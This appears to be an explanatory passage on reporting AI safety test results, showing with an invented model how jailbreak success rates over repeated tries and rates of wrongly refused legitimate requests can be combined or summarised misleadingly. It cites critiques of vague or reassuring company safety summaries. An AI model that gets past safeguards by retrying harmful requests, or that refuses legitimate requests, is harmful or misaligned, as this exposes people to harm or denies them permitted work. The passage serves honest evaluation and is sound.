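Most people will read only a summary, not the tables. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* criticises Anthropic for reporting declines in safety, including weaker protection against prompt injection, under a reassuring headline. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra calls the model "significantly more robust" to jailbreaks without giving a rate or a number of tries. Even a summary with accurate numbers can mislead, as with the invented model.

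The statement "The model is 99.3% safe" gives the share of single responses that were harmless, but omits the number of tries and the kind of request. A reader might assume that 0.7% of all conversations go wrong, although the test used only requests that the model should refuse. A reader who knows the formula for repeated tries could calculate a 51% chance of failure within 100 tries, although the measured figure was 13%. A better summary would be: "When we sent requests that the model should refuse, 0.7% of single responses were harmful. Within 100 tries, 13% of the requests produced at least one harmful response."

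When each of the 500 harmful requests was tried 200 times, 100 produced at least one harmful response, and 70 of those produced only one. A critic or a rival company might summarize this as "One in five harmful requests gets past the safeguards," which leaves out the number of tries. A fair summary would read, "Within 200 tries, 20% of harmful requests produced at least one harmful response. Within five tries, 2.4% did." Adding the per-user figure of 1.1%, along with the retries it assumes, would show that the 20% isn't the share of people who get a harmful answer.

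On one try, the model gives harmful answers to 0.7% of harmful requests and wrongly refuses 4.4% of legitimate ones. Within ten tries, the figures are 3.7% and 2.0%. Reporting only the 0.7% and the 2.0% makes the model look better than it is, because it combines the lower rate of harmful answers, from one try, with the lower rate of wrong refusals, from ten. The model can't have both low rates at once, because the same retries that get a legitimate request answered also give a harmful one more chances to succeed.
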